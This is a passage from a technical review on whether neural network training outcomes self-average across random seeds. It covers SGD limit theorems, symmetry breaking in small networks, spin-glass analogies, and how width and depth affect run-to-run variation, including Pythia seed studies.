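Reents and Urbanczik (1998), in *Self-averaging and On-line Learning*, worked out general conditions under which order parameters follow a deterministic path as N grows. Near the path, the drift must change smoothly with the order parameters. The starting values and the average one-step changes must also approach those in the equations as N grows. Everywhere, even far from the path, the typical size of an increment, multiplied by N, may grow at most in proportion to the order parameters. Under these conditions, the variance around the path after αN steps goes to zero. In the simplest case, their bound on this variance is proportional to exp(4Aα)/N for some constant A. The bound grows exponentially with α because the dynamics can amplify an early deviation. The linear student meets these conditions.

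If the limit on increments holds only near the path, Reents and Urbanczik can prove convergence only in probability, which limits how often runs stray but not how far. Their proof uses a modified rule that stops all updates once the order parameters leave a region around the path. This rule satisfies every condition, so nearly all its runs stay inside the region, where the two rules are identical. The proof does not cover the few runs that leave, and those can dominate the average.

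One example is a random walk in which a vector J starts at length zero. Each step adds a random Gaussian vector multiplied by (Q − 1)/N, where Q is the squared length of J. The limiting equation is dQ/dt = (Q − 1)², where t is the number of steps divided by N, so Q follows t/(1 + t) and approaches 1. But with a probability of roughly exp(−N³/2), the first step carries Q above N. Each step is then larger than the last, and Q grows faster than exponentially. Although this is very unlikely, the growth is so fast that the average of Q diverges as N increases.

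Q does not self-average in this walk, although almost every run would give t/(1 + t). Convergence in probability is enough for a developer who wants to know whether the next run will resemble the last. Vanishing variance is a stronger property, and a modest number of runs cannot confirm it, because they would almost certainly not include a rare catastrophe.

### Any closed set of statistics

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-Dimensional Limit Theorems for SGD*, proved a theorem that also covers starting points and noise. They consider online SGD with step size δ on any suitable loss, and a fixed number of summary statistics u, such as overlaps, lengths or the loss itself. The statistics must be closed: as the dimension n grows, their average change and the covariance of their random changes must depend on u alone. With time t equal to δ times the number of steps, the distribution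 of the whole path of u converges to that of the solution of

du = h(u) dt + √Σ(u) dB, with u(0) drawn from ν

Here h is the drift, the volatility Σ sets the strength of the remaining noise, and B is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. The distribution of the statistics at the start of training has the limit ν.

The terms in the limit depend on how fast the step size δ shrinks as n grows. If δ shrinks fast enough, Σ is zero and h is the drift of gradient descent on the population loss, the average loss over all possible data. At one particular rate, called the critical step size, h can include a correction and Σ can be nonzero. If δ shrinks more slowly, the limit may not exist. The two-layer student with a fixed η is at the critical step size, and the η² term in the equation for Q is its correction. For the linear student, this term causes the permanent error under label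 noise and makes training diverge when η exceeds 2.

Ben Arous and colleagues illustrate the effect on matrix PCA, the task of finding a hidden direction in a stream of noisy matrices. The signal has strength λ, and the critical step size is c/n. Let m be the component of the current estimate along the hidden direction and r the squared length of the rest. The limiting equations are

dm/dt = 4m(λ − m² − r)

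dr/dt = −8(m² + r)(r − c)

When steps are far smaller than 1/n (c = 0), r decays to zero and the estimate aligns perfectly with the hidden direction, provided m does not start at zero. When c = 1, r settles at 1. The estimate then ends with no alignment to the hidden direction if λ is below 1, and with a cosine of only 0.41 to it at λ = 1.2. Smaller steps avoid this loss of alignment but need more examples.

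### One equation, many starting points

In all the examples that Ben Arous and colleagues study, Σ is zero for the most natural statistics, even at the critical step size, so the limiting equation for these statistics is deterministic. It gives a single outcome only if every run starts from the same point. Goldt and colleagues assume this explicitly in their theorem, whereas Ben Arous and colleagues allow the starting points to have any limiting distribution ν. If ν is spread out, runs that start from different points follow different paths.

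Random starting weights spread ν only in some cases. An overlap between long random vectors is an average over many entries, so it starts within about 1/√N of a fixed value. But a student with four hidden units has only four output weights, and if the program draws each from a standard Gaussian distribution, their starting values vary between runs as much with a million inputs as with a hundred. Whether this spread lasts depends on h, since the paths may all lead to the same final state or to several.

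Even a tiny spread can matter if the starting point is an unstable balance. In matrix PCA, a random estimate starts with m of order 1/√n, which tends to zero, and the limiting equation keeps m = 0 there forever. Ben Arous and colleagues therefore magnify m by √n. With c = 1 and r settled at 1, the magnified value y follows

dy = 4(λ − 1) y dt + 2√2 dB

This equation is random. If λ is greater than 1, y grows exponentially, and its sign is random. Ben Arous and colleagues expect SGD to reach one of the two end points, m = ±√(λ − 1), after a number of steps proportional to n log n. For large n, this exceeds any fixed multiple of n and is long enough for the exponential in Reents and Urbanczik's bound to cancel the factor 1/N. In simulations by Ben Arous and colleagues with n = 1,500, y drifts away from zero at λ = 1.2 and returns to it at λ = 0.8.

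The two end points have the same loss, because an estimate and its negative describe the same matrix. The final loss therefore self-averages, although the sign of m does not. During the escape, the loss also differs between runs, because a run with a larger y leaves the balance earlier.

Some dispositions also depend on magnified statistics, such as how a Hebb student labels the unfamiliar cluster. The linear student has a similar bias after long training with label noise. Its average error over such a cluster has mean zero and variance D across runs, for any large N, so the bias is typically as large as the student's error on a single ordinary input.

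In matrix PCA the two end points have the same loss, so the random choice between them is harmless. But in some two-layer classifiers that Ben Arous and colleagues analyzed, random starting weights lead to good or bad classifiers with fixed probabilities, however large the dimension.

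## How the outcome can stay random however large the system

### Two hidden units and a coin toss

Ben Arous and colleagues studied a task with two clusters of inputs, one centered on a vector μ of length 1 and the other on −μ. The network has to classify each input by cluster. A single layer would be enough, but they used two hidden units. Unit i outputs w_i·x if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, weighted by v_1 and v_2, and converts the sum into a probability. A positive sum favors the μ cluster, and a negative sum favors the −μ cluster.

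A good classifier needs one unit that responds to the μ cluster and has a positive output weight, and another that responds to the −μ cluster and has a negative one. Let m_i = w_i·μ. If the number of inputs N is large and the clusters are tight, online SGD follows

dm_i/dt = ½ s_i v_i − p m_i

dv_i/dt = ½ s_i m_i − p v_i

Here p is the strength of a penalty on large weights, and s_i is the probability the network assigns to the wrong class on the cluster that unit i responds to.

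Each equation pulls one quantity toward the sign of the other. At the start, m_i is of order 1/√N, while v_i is drawn from a standard Gaussian and is of order 1. So m_i soon takes the sign of v_i, and v_i never changes sign. With probability 1/2, v_1 and v_2 start with opposite signs, and the units correctly learn different clusters. Otherwise they start with the same sign, and both units learn the same cluster. If both output weights are positive, for example, the network's weighted sum can't be negative, so it misclassifies the whole −μ cluster.

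This is an example of symmetry breaking because the recipe treats the two clusters alike, but each hidden unit has to settle on one. The error ends up near 0 or near 1/2 with equal probability, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1/4, and its relative variance R_X is 1 however large N is. Ben Arous and colleagues ran SGD 500 times with 500 inputs and 50,000 examples per run, and the share of good classifiers matched the predicted half. Some experiments that repeat the training of language models also give bimodal results.

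A developer could spot the bad runs here because their training loss is higher. At p = 0.1, the loss including the penalty is 0.50 for a good classifier and 0.60 for a poor one.

The poor classifiers are also unstable, so a run may eventually leave them. To do so, one output weight has to shrink to zero and change sign, and the randomness of the updates hardly helps. In the limit of perfectly tight clusters, the noise in the two output weights has covariance p²a_i a_j, where a_1 and a_2 are their current values. This is a single random push along (a_1, a_2), which makes both weights larger or smaller without changing their ratio, so the run cannot cross to a good classifier. With some spread in the clusters it can, but this takes much longer than the initial convergence. The coin toss therefore describes training whose length is proportional to N, and much longer training could give a different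 result.

### Four roles to fill

The XOR ("exclusive or") task has four clusters. Those at μ and −μ form one class, and those at ν and −ν, at right angles to the first two, form the other. No single-layer network can separate these classes, but a network with four hidden units can if each unit responds to a different cluster.

Each unit's role is again random, and depends on two signs. The sign of its output weight determines which class it supports, and so which pair of clusters it can learn. The sign of its initial overlap with μ or ν determines which cluster of that pair it learns. The size of that overlap shrinks as N grows, but its sign remains just as random. Each unit therefore falls into one of four roles with probability 1/4 each, and training quickly reaches the best classifier only if every role has at least one unit.

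With K hidden units, a given role stays empty with probability (3/4)^K, and two given roles both stay empty with probability (1/2)^K. Inclusion-exclusion gives the probability that none is empty:

1 − 4(3/4)^K + 6(1/2)^K − 4(1/4)^K

For K = 4 this is 3/32. Ben Arous and colleagues derive the same value differently. Two of the four output weights must be positive and two negative, which has probability 3/8. Each pair then solves its own version of the two-cluster problem with probability 1/2, so the total is 3/8 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/32. For general K, they sum over the number of positive output weights, and the sum simplifies to the formula above.

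| Hidden units K | Probability that all four roles are filled |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.094 |
| 6 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.987 |
| 40 | 0.99996 |

So with four units, SGD first converges to a poor classifier with probability 29/32, even though four units are enough for the task. Another 500 runs with 500 inputs matched this fraction. Adding inputs does not reduce the probability of failure, but it falls exponentially with the number of hidden units, K. Ben Arous and colleagues describe this as a rigorous example of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which proposes that large networks succeed because they contain more small subnetworks that might start well by chance.

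The width a network needs depends on the number of roles. If a task had 1,000 equally likely roles and the same counting applied, a network would need about 11,500 units to fill them all with 99% probability. The roles in a real task aren't known in advance, and some may be much less likely than others, so the 20 units that nearly suffice for XOR are a poor guide to the width a real task needs.

### When a difference in weights matters

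With four hidden units, the XOR equations have 24 stable end points, one for each way of assigning the four units to the four clusters. Swapping two hidden units together with their output weights changes the list of weights but not the output for any input, so a developer can ignore the differences between these end points.

In 56% of all four-unit runs, exactly one cluster has no unit. These failed runs all have the same loss, but the cluster without a unit can be any of the four. If a developer kept only these runs, their overall error would be the same, but their error on inputs near μ would vary. Similarly, in the two-cluster task, half of the poor classifiers fail on one cluster and half on the other.

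*On the Impact of Overparameterization* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2023) analyzes a model in which one can exactly separate the weight differences that change the learned function from those that don't. Each hidden unit squares its weighted sum, and the network averages the results. If W is the matrix whose columns are the units' weight vectors, suitably scaled, the output depends on the weights only through the product WWᵀ, so different matrices with the same product compute the same function. Training follows gradient descent in very small steps on the population loss, so the starting weights are the only source of randomness.

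If the student has at least as many hidden units as the teacher, training recovers the teacher's function with probability 1, so the learned behavior doesn't depend on the starting weights, even though the final weights do. A student with fewer units can't fully copy the teacher. If the strengths of the teacher's directions all differ, the student learns the strongest ones, and training again leads to a single function. But if the strengths are equal, Martin and colleagues show that every choice of which teacher directions to learn gives the same loss but a different function.

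Suppose a student with one hidden unit learns from a teacher with two equally strong directions at right angles. The student can reach the minimum loss by pointing in any direction in the plane spanned by the teacher's directions. The solution for the course of training implies that the student's overlaps with the two teacher directions keep the same ratio as they grow, so the student ends up pointing along the projection of its starting weights onto that plane. If the starting weights are Gaussian, the student's final angle φ with the first teacher direction is uniformly random.

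On inputs that lie only along the first teacher direction, the student's output is (4/3) cos²φ times the teacher's. This factor averages 2/3 over runs, and its relative variance is 1/2 whatever the dimension. The loss is exactly the same in every run, so one could not detect this variation from the loss, just as one could not tell from the Hebb students' error how they labeled the unfamiliar cluster.

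### Random waiting times

Even when all runs end with the same function, they may take different times to reach it. Rangriz (2025), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, studied students that apply a function f to a single weighted sum and learn from a teacher that does the same. How learning begins depends on the information exponent of f, which is the lowest degree above zero that appears when f is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family with one member of each degree. If the exponent is 1, the examples pull the student toward the teacher from the outset. If it is 2 or more, the examples exert no pull on a student uncorrelated with the teacher, and a random start gives a correlation m of only about 1/√N.

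Phase retrieval is the case f(x) = x², with an exponent of 2. Let the step size be c/N, let r² be the squared length of the student's weights perpendicular to the teacher after it has settled, and let σ² be the variance of the label noise. The magnified correlation y = √N m then follows

dy = 12(1 − r²) y dt + 4r √(c(15r⁴ − 18r² + 15 + σ²)) dB

where B is again Brownian motion and t the number of steps times the step size. With c = 0.05 and no label noise, r² settles at 0.443, so the equation becomes dy = 6.69 y dt + 1.88 dB. After a short time, y is close to Z exp(6.69t), where Z is a Gaussian random number that stays fixed for the rest of the escape. About 63% of the variance of Z comes from the starting weights and 37% from the early examples. Two runs with the same starting weights but different data would still escape at different times.

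The correlation m reaches 0.1 at time

[ln(0.1√N) − ln|Z|] / 6.69

The first term grows slowly with N. The second is random, and its standard deviation is 1.11/6.69 whatever N is. Dividing by c converts these times into examples per input:

| Inputs N | Average examples per input before m reaches 0.1 | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 36% |
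| 1,000,000 | 16.2 | 3.3 | 21% |
| 100,000,000 | 23.1 | 3.3 | 14% |

The waiting time self-averages, but only because its mean keeps growing. Its relative variance falls as 1/(ln N)², so ten thousand times as many inputs reduce the fractional spread by little more than half. However large N is, if we stop every run at the average waiting time, some students will have learned a good deal and others very little. This difference disappears once all the students have escaped. The sign of m remains random but harmless, as in matrix PCA.

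Rangriz shows that for exponents of 3 or more, the drift instead pulls y back toward zero. The correlation then fluctuates at a size of about 1/√N throughout any training whose length is proportional to N, so the student learns almost nothing about the teacher in that time. Phase retrieval can also behave this way if the label noise has a variance above 4 and the step size is in a narrow range near the largest workable value.

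### Good and poor states that coexist

Training can also have several stable end points, but this does not by itself make the outcome random. Ben Arous and colleagues give an example in tensor PCA, which replaces the noisy matrices of matrix PCA with arrays of three or more dimensions. For three-dimensional arrays, a signal strength of 4 and a step size of 1/n, their equations have two stable states, one with a component of 0 along the hidden direction and the other with a component of 1. Once the rest of the estimate has settled, a run with a component above 0.296 rises to 1, and a run below that falls to 0. A random start has a component of only about 1/√n, so in high dimensions practically every run ends at 0.

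The perceptron with weights restricted to ±1 has two such states as well. The calculation is simplest for training with a lot of random noise, which *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* describes. The number of students with overlap R to the teacher is about exp(N S(R)), where

S(R) = −[(1 + R)/2] ln[(1 + R)/2] − [(1 − R)/2] ln[(1 − R)/2]

Training noise at temperature T favors students with fewer errors. It gives each student a weight of about exp(−N a ε), where ε = arccos(R)/π is the generalization error and a is the number of examples per weight divided by T. The total weight of all students with overlap R is then exp(−N f(R)), with

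f(R) = a arccos(R)/π − S(R)

The student that copies the teacher exactly has f = 0, since it makes no errors and there is only one such student. At a = 1.9, f has a second minimum at R = 0.68, where the error is 26% and f is 0.058. A barrier at R = 0.93, where f is 0.076, separates the two.

The poor state has the larger total weight below a = 1.70, and the perfect copy has the larger weight above it. The poor state remains a local minimum until a = 2.08, so between these values it is metastable. At a = 1.9, a student with 1,000 weights can leave the poor state only by passing through overlaps that are about e^18, or tens of millions, times less likely. Training that starts from random weights would therefore stay in the poor state for a time that grows exponentially with N, while training that starts at the teacher would remain at the perfect copy. This dependence of a student's state on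 its history is called hysteresis.

The same thing happens without training noise. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), exponentially many students fit a typical training set below about 1.245 examples per weight, and only the teacher fits it above that. *Teacher-student learning for a binary perceptron with quantum fluctuations* (2021) finds in a replica-symmetric calculation that the poor state persists beyond this transition, up to about 1.492 examples per weight. Barbier and colleagues cite an earlier argument that metastable states exist at least up to 1.628, and leave open whether an efficient algorithm can find the teacher whenever the data determine it.

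Continuous weights don't always prevent such jumps. *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models* (2018) considers the parity machine, whose output is the product of the signs of its hidden units. With three or more units, the student's typical overlap with the teacher is zero until the training set reaches a certain size, and then it jumps. The zero-overlap state, in which the student memorizes its examples, remains metastable. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) reports a jump in a single-layer model with continuous weights, where the label depends periodically on the weighted sum. Between the transition and the end of the metastable state, a message-passing algorithm that started with no information about the teacher stayed on the poorly generalizing branch.

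In these models, the starting point determines the branch, and random starts are so alike that nearly every run takes the same one. Chance has more influence close to the transition. There the two states have almost equal total statistical weight, and which is larger depends on sums over the training examples that vary by about √N between training sets. Away from the transition, a systematic difference proportional to N outweighs this variation. The range of data sizes in which the particular training set determines the outcome should therefore shrink as 1/√N, to roughly 3% of the transition value at 1,000 weights and 0.3% at 100,000. A very large system is unlikely to fall in this range unless the task has many separate transitions at different data sizes.

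### Why spin glasses differ from sample to sample

In spin glasses, quantities can vary between samples throughout a phase. The random energy model, a simplified spin glass, shows how this can happen even when the free energy self-averages. It has 2^N configurations, whose energies are independent Gaussian numbers with variance proportional to N. Below a critical temperature T_c, a few configurations with the lowest energies have nearly all the probability.

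The lowest energy is proportional to N and varies between samples only by order 1, so the free energy per spin is almost the same in every sample. But the gaps between the lowest energies are also of order 1, comparable to the temperature, and they determine how the probability is divided among configurations. At half the critical temperature, the second-lowest configuration is U² times as likely as the lowest, where U is uniformly random between 0 and 1. In half of all samples it is less than a quarter as likely, and in one in ten it is at least 81% as likely.

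One can measure this by the probability that two configurations drawn from the same sample coincide. Its mean over samples is 1 − T/T_c, and its variance is (T/T_c)(1 − T/T_c)/3. At half the critical temperature, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.29, however large N is. In learning, the configurations would be students and the energy would be the training loss. The minimum loss per weight would be the same for every training set, but some training sets would concentrate the probability on one student, while others would spread it over several very different students.

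The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, in which every pair of spins has a random coupling, is more realistic because its energies are not independent. Two configurations can also partly agree, which physicists measure by their overlap, the share of spins on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. *General properties of overlap probability distributions in disordered spin systems* credits Pastur and Shcherbina with proving that the model's free energy self-averages. According to *Ordering and Broken Symmetry in Short-Ranged Spin Glasses*, the distribution of overlaps does not self-average. Below the critical temperature, the distribution averaged over samples covers a whole interval of values, but individual samples have different distributions even in the limit of infinite size.

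*About the overlap distribution in mean field spin glass models* (2012) proves that if the model's fluctuating order parameter self-averaged, the overlap would have to be a single number, as it is in the replica-symmetric theory of the perceptron. *Spin Glasses* adds that in the accepted solution, due to the physicist Giorgio Parisi, the probability law governing how the overlap distribution varies between samples does self-average. A training recipe might likewise determine the probability of each behavior without determining how any one model behaves.

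Physicists still dispute how much of this picture applies to magnets in which only neighboring spins interact. The simulations in *Spin glass overlap barriers in three and four dimensions* compared how the energy and the height of the free-energy barriers between different overlaps vary across samples. The energy was strongly peaked around its median. The barrier heights were spread much more widely, and their spread changed very little with system size. The simulations covered only limited sizes, so they can't rule out that the spread eventually shrinks.

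A spin glass can also be extremely sensitive to its couplings, which physicists call disorder chaos. *Disorder chaos and multiple valleys in spin glasses* (2009) traces the idea for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model to Bray and Moore. It shows that if one replaces a small random fraction of the couplings with new draws, a typical low-temperature configuration of the new system has almost no overlap with one of the old. *On the stability of solutions to random optimization problems under small perturbations* (2024) shows that the old and new ground states, the configurations with the lowest energy, are almost unrelated if the change is much larger than 1/log n, where n is the number of spins. This threshold falls as n grows, so larger systems are more sensitive.

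*Spin glass phase at zero temperature in the Edwards-Anderson model* (2023) proves that, on a lattice of side length L where only neighbors interact, a change in the couplings much larger than 1/L is enough to cause disorder chaos in the ground state. In a ferromagnet, whose couplings all favor alignment, a small change in their strengths doesn't change the ground state. A training loss with one strongly curved minimum is closer to the ferromagnet, because replacing a few examples moves the minimum only slightly. A loss with many separate low minima could behave more like the spin glass, and replacing 1% of the examples could change which minimum is lowest. But SGD doesn't search for the lowest minimum, and it may reach the same region of weights before and after the change.

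## How variation between runs changes with width and depth

In the XOR task, adding hidden units made failure rare, but adding inputs did not help. Width also reduces variation in networks that have no separate roles to fill. Suppose the training data are fixed and only the starting weights are random. These weights are independent across hidden units, so the average of a quantity over a layer of n units varies less between runs as n grows. If a trained network's behavior depends only on such averages, it will be nearly the same in every run when the network is wide.

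### The kernel as an average over hidden units

Let f(x) be a network's output for the input x. A gradient step on a training example x′ moves each weight θ_p in proportion to ∂f(x′)/∂θ_p. The output for any other input x then changes in proportion to

K(x, x′) = sum over all weights p of ∂f(x)/∂θ_p × ∂f(x′)/∂θ_p

This is the network's neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on x′ affects the output for x. As long as the kernel stays constant, the kernel, the initial outputs and the labels together determine the course of training.

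Take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = (1/√n) × (sum of a_i g(w_i·x)), where g is the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its kernel is

K(x, x′) = (1/n) × sum over units i of [g(w_i·x) g(w_i·x′) + a_i² g′(w_i·x) g′(w_i·x′) x·x′]

The kernel K(x, x) is an average of n independent terms. With standard Gaussian weights and an input of length 1, each term has mean 1 and variance 3, so the kernel's relative variance at width n is 3/n. It typically deviates from its mean by 17% at width 100 and by 1.7% at width 10,000.

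Unlike the kernel, the initial output doesn't self-average as width grows. Each a_i is as likely to be negative as positive, so the initial output has mean zero, and the factor 1/√n keeps its variance at 1/2 however wide the layer is.

### From the kernel to the error

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, extended this reasoning to networks with several hidden layers. At fixed depth, most weights connect one hidden layer to the next, so the number of weights, which N now denotes instead of the number of inputs, grows as n². The kernel's fluctuation of order 1/√n is therefore of order N^(−1/4). Training also changes the kernel, but only by order 1/n, or N^(−1/2). In a large network, the random differences between initial kernels therefore have the larger effect, making each run's final function differ from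 the average over runs by an amount δf of order N^(−1/4).

For squared error, the effect on performance takes one line. If f̄ is the average function and y the correct output, one run's error on an input is

(f̄ + δf − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + 2δf(f̄ − y) + δf²

The middle term averages to zero over runs, so the variation between runs raises the average error by the mean of δf², which is of order N^(−1/2). In classification, only the sign of the output matters, and δf shifts the boundary where the sign changes. Geiger and colleagues argue that the boundary moves in either direction about equally often, so the first-order effects cancel and the excess error again grows as δf². A network with 100 times as many weights should have a tenth of the excess error.

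Geiger and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell even from odd digits in 10,000 MNIST images, with 20 runs per size. Their formula, fitted to the results, gives an average error of 6.6% at 100,000 weights, 5.9% at a million and 5.4% in the limit of infinite size. When they averaged the outputs of the 20 runs, the error hardly depended on size once the networks were large enough to fit the training data. This supports the view that the larger networks did better mainly because they varied less between runs. When they fitted the exponent as well, they got −0.42 instead of the predicted −0.5. The errors of individual runs also stayed close to their average, and they describe the test error as self-averaging.

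But the variation between runs peaks at the smallest size that can fit all the training data, rather than falling steadily with size. The training loss in these experiments requires every output to clear a fixed margin. A network just above that size can barely separate the two classes, so it has to scale up all its outputs to reach the margin, which magnifies the differences between runs. An experiment that compared only two sizes below the peak would suggest that variation grows with size.

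### Traces of the starting weights

The initial outputs are a second source of variation, and width doesn't remove it. For an infinitely wide network trained on squared error until it fits its examples, Geiger and colleagues write the final output as the sum of three parts:

- the initial output f₀(x)
- minus the kernel's prediction of f₀(x) from the initial outputs on the training inputs
- plus the kernel's prediction from the training labels

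The last part is the same in every run. The first two cancel exactly on the training inputs and nearly cancel close to them, but not elsewhere. For example, if we train only the output weights of a very wide network on a single example, the output for a new input of the same length keeps a fraction 1 − c² of its initial variance between runs, where c is the correlation over runs between the initial outputs for the two inputs. That fraction is 19% if c is 0.9 and 75% if c is 0.5.

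This variance shrinks with more training examples, and Geiger and colleagues considered it negligible for their data, but their test images came from the same source as their training images. On inputs far from all the training data, much of the initial randomness can remain after training, however wide the network is. Two very wide networks, like the Hebb students, can then have the same error but give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. One remedy is to train the difference f − f₀, which starts at zero for every input. Geiger and colleagues tried this and found no qualitative change in their results.

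### When hidden units learn features

In the limit described so far, each weight barely moves, so the hidden units never learn to detect new patterns, or features, in the data. Dividing the output by n instead of √n, and raising the learning rate to compensate, gives a different limit. The initial output is then of order 1/√n, so it vanishes as the network widens. The output can change only if the hidden units change substantially, so the kernel changes too. This scaling is called the mean-field or maximal update parameterization.

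Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculated how much networks vary between runs in this setting. Their order parameters q are the network's predictions and kernels at every moment of training. Over random starting weights, the probability of a given course q is proportional to exp(n S(q)), much like the integral in the replica calculation, except that n is the width instead of the number of inputs. For large n, nearly every run stays close to the course that maximizes S, and the variance around that course is proportional to 1/n. Because q includes the predictions on individual test inputs, these also agree between runs in the limit. Simulations of 1,000 small networks trained on a single example matched the predicted variances, and stronger feature learning reduced the final variance on a test input.

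The constant in front of 1/n depends on the task. In a two-layer linear network trained on P unrelated inputs, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the variance of the training error grows as P/n, because each example adds its own fluctuation. Their approximation fails once P is comparable to n. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (Ariosto, 2024) points out that the usual infinite-width limit keeps the size of the training set fixed, whereas in practice that size is often comparable to the width. If developers increase the width and the data together, the 1/n law alone doesn't imply that runs will agree more closely.

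Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained eight convolutional networks at each of several widths on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs. The wider networks varied more after the same number of training steps, because they had learned faster, but varied less at the same training accuracy. Comparisons between network sizes therefore depend on whether the networks are matched by training steps or by performance.

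### Do practical networks reach the limit?

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) compared networks of different widths under the feature-learning scaling. Such networks necessarily have different starting weights, so close agreement between them implies that neither width nor the random draw of starting weights matters much. The loss, the score for the correct answer on individual test inputs, and internal representations such as the attention patterns of transformers all became more alike as width grew.

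The width needed depended on the task. About 128 channels per layer were enough for one pass through CIFAR-5m, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images. Four passes through ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, took about 512. Transformers trained on the Wikipedia text in Wikitext-103 needed a width of about 4,000 for one pass. Vyas and colleagues note that the language model GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, so practical models can be this wide.

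But on ImageNet and on text, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then fell behind, so keeping the agreement through longer training required greater width. Vyas and colleagues caution that their results apply to a fixed training time, not to cases where developers increase width and training time together, as they usually do with language models. The test inputs also resembled the training data, so the experiment can't show whether wide networks agree on unfamiliar inputs.

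Vyas and colleagues then separated the variation between runs from the systematic disadvantage of narrow networks. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes the variation, but the average still performed worse than a single wide network. Geiger and colleagues had found the opposite for CIFAR-10, where averaging 20 networks with 64 channels per layer gave about 80.7% accuracy, against about 77.5% for the widest single networks. One difference is that Geiger's group trained repeatedly on the same 50,000 images, while Vyas's comparison used mostly fresh data. When Vyas and colleagues reused a set of 50,000 images with half the labels noisy, the variation between runs became much larger, and some averages of narrow networks beat averages of wider ones, which suggests that reusing data makes the random draw matter more.

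### Why depth works the other way

An average over a layer's units becomes more stable as the layer widens, but each successive layer multiplies the signal's size by a random factor. In a ReLU layer with Gaussian starting weights, each unit's squared output is zero half the time and the square of a Gaussian number otherwise, so its relative variance is 5. The average over n units has a relative variance of 5/n, which agrees with a lemma in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (2022).

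With the usual scaling, the factor has mean 1 and mean square 1 + 5/n. The distribution of Gaussian weights is the same in every direction, so the factors for different layers are independent. After d layers, the mean square of their product is (1 + 5/n)^d, or about exp(5d/n), so the relative variance of the squared size is about exp(5d/n) − 1. This variance goes to zero as the network widens at fixed depth, but stays the same if d grows in proportion to n.

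Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a more complete result that also covers many other distributions of starting weights. When depth d and width n grow together, the logarithm of the squared size is approximately Gaussian with mean −β/2 and variance β, where β is 5d/n for ReLU layers and 2d/n for linear ones. The squared size is therefore approximately log-normal. For ReLU networks, this distribution describes how strongly the output responds to a small change in the input.

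| Layers d | Width n | Relative variance of squared size | Median as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 98% |
| 20 | 100 | 1.7 | 61% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 1.7 | 61% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 1.7 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 150 | 8% |

Unlike in the coin-flip example, taking the logarithm doesn't restore self-averaging here, because the logarithm's mean and variance both stay finite as the network grows, and its relative variance remains at 4/β.

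The neural tangent kernel also varies more between runs as the ratio of depth to width grows. In *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), Hanin and Nica showed that the mean of K(x, x)² divided by the square of the mean of K(x, x) grows as exp(5d/n), up to constant factors, where d is depth and n is width. If depth grows in proportion to width, the kernel therefore stays random even in the limit of infinite width. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) likewise finds that the corrections for finite width depend on the ratio of depth to width.

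These theorems describe fully connected networks before training. Hanin and Nica say such networks are hard to train unless d/n is fairly small, so the networks that vary most between random initializations are unlikely to reach users. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers, which is less than 1% of its width. Transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, so the signal isn't simply a product of random layers. Hanin and Nica leave open how far their results extend to residual networks.

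### Language models trained from different seeds

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, directly measured how closely runs agree. They used Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training, and compared five seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For 4,662 tokens of text, they computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two runs' predictions, which is zero when all the probabilities match and grows as they differ.

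The divergence went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, all the models gave nearly equal probability to every token, and the divergence hardly changed.
2. From step 16 to 256, it fell sharply as the models learned how common each token is.
3. From step 256 to about 2,000, it rose sharply as they began to use the preceding text, each in a different way.
4. After that, it fell slowly in the larger models. The smallest models mostly stopped changing and finished about as far apart as they had started.

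The loss fell throughout, including the third phase. The runs were therefore all getting better at predicting text while their predictions moved apart.

By the end of training, the runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", but they disagreed more on rare tokens than they had before training. An average over ordinary text can hide this disagreement because it gives rare tokens little weight. Fehlauer and colleagues found similar phases on BLiMP, a test in which models choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. Their text sample was small and entirely English. The largest models are both deeper and wider than the smallest, so the trend can't be attributed to width alone.

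*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared where Pythia models direct their attention in 850 documents, with ten runs at each of the same five sizes. The average agreement between one run and the other nine rose from 0.78 at 14 million parameters to 0.95 at 160 million, and was 0.94 at 410 million. Internal behavior became more uniform across runs as size increased to 160 million parameters, but five sizes are too few to tell whether the remaining difference would vanish in larger models.

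There is little evidence from larger models. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds for most of its models of up to 3.1 billion parameters, and describes such replication as uncommon at this scale. In one configuration with 1.3 billion parameters, two runs trained successfully and the third diverged. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) gives an example of four runs that differed only in their seed, two of which diverged. With clean data, none of its 20 seeds diverged at any size.

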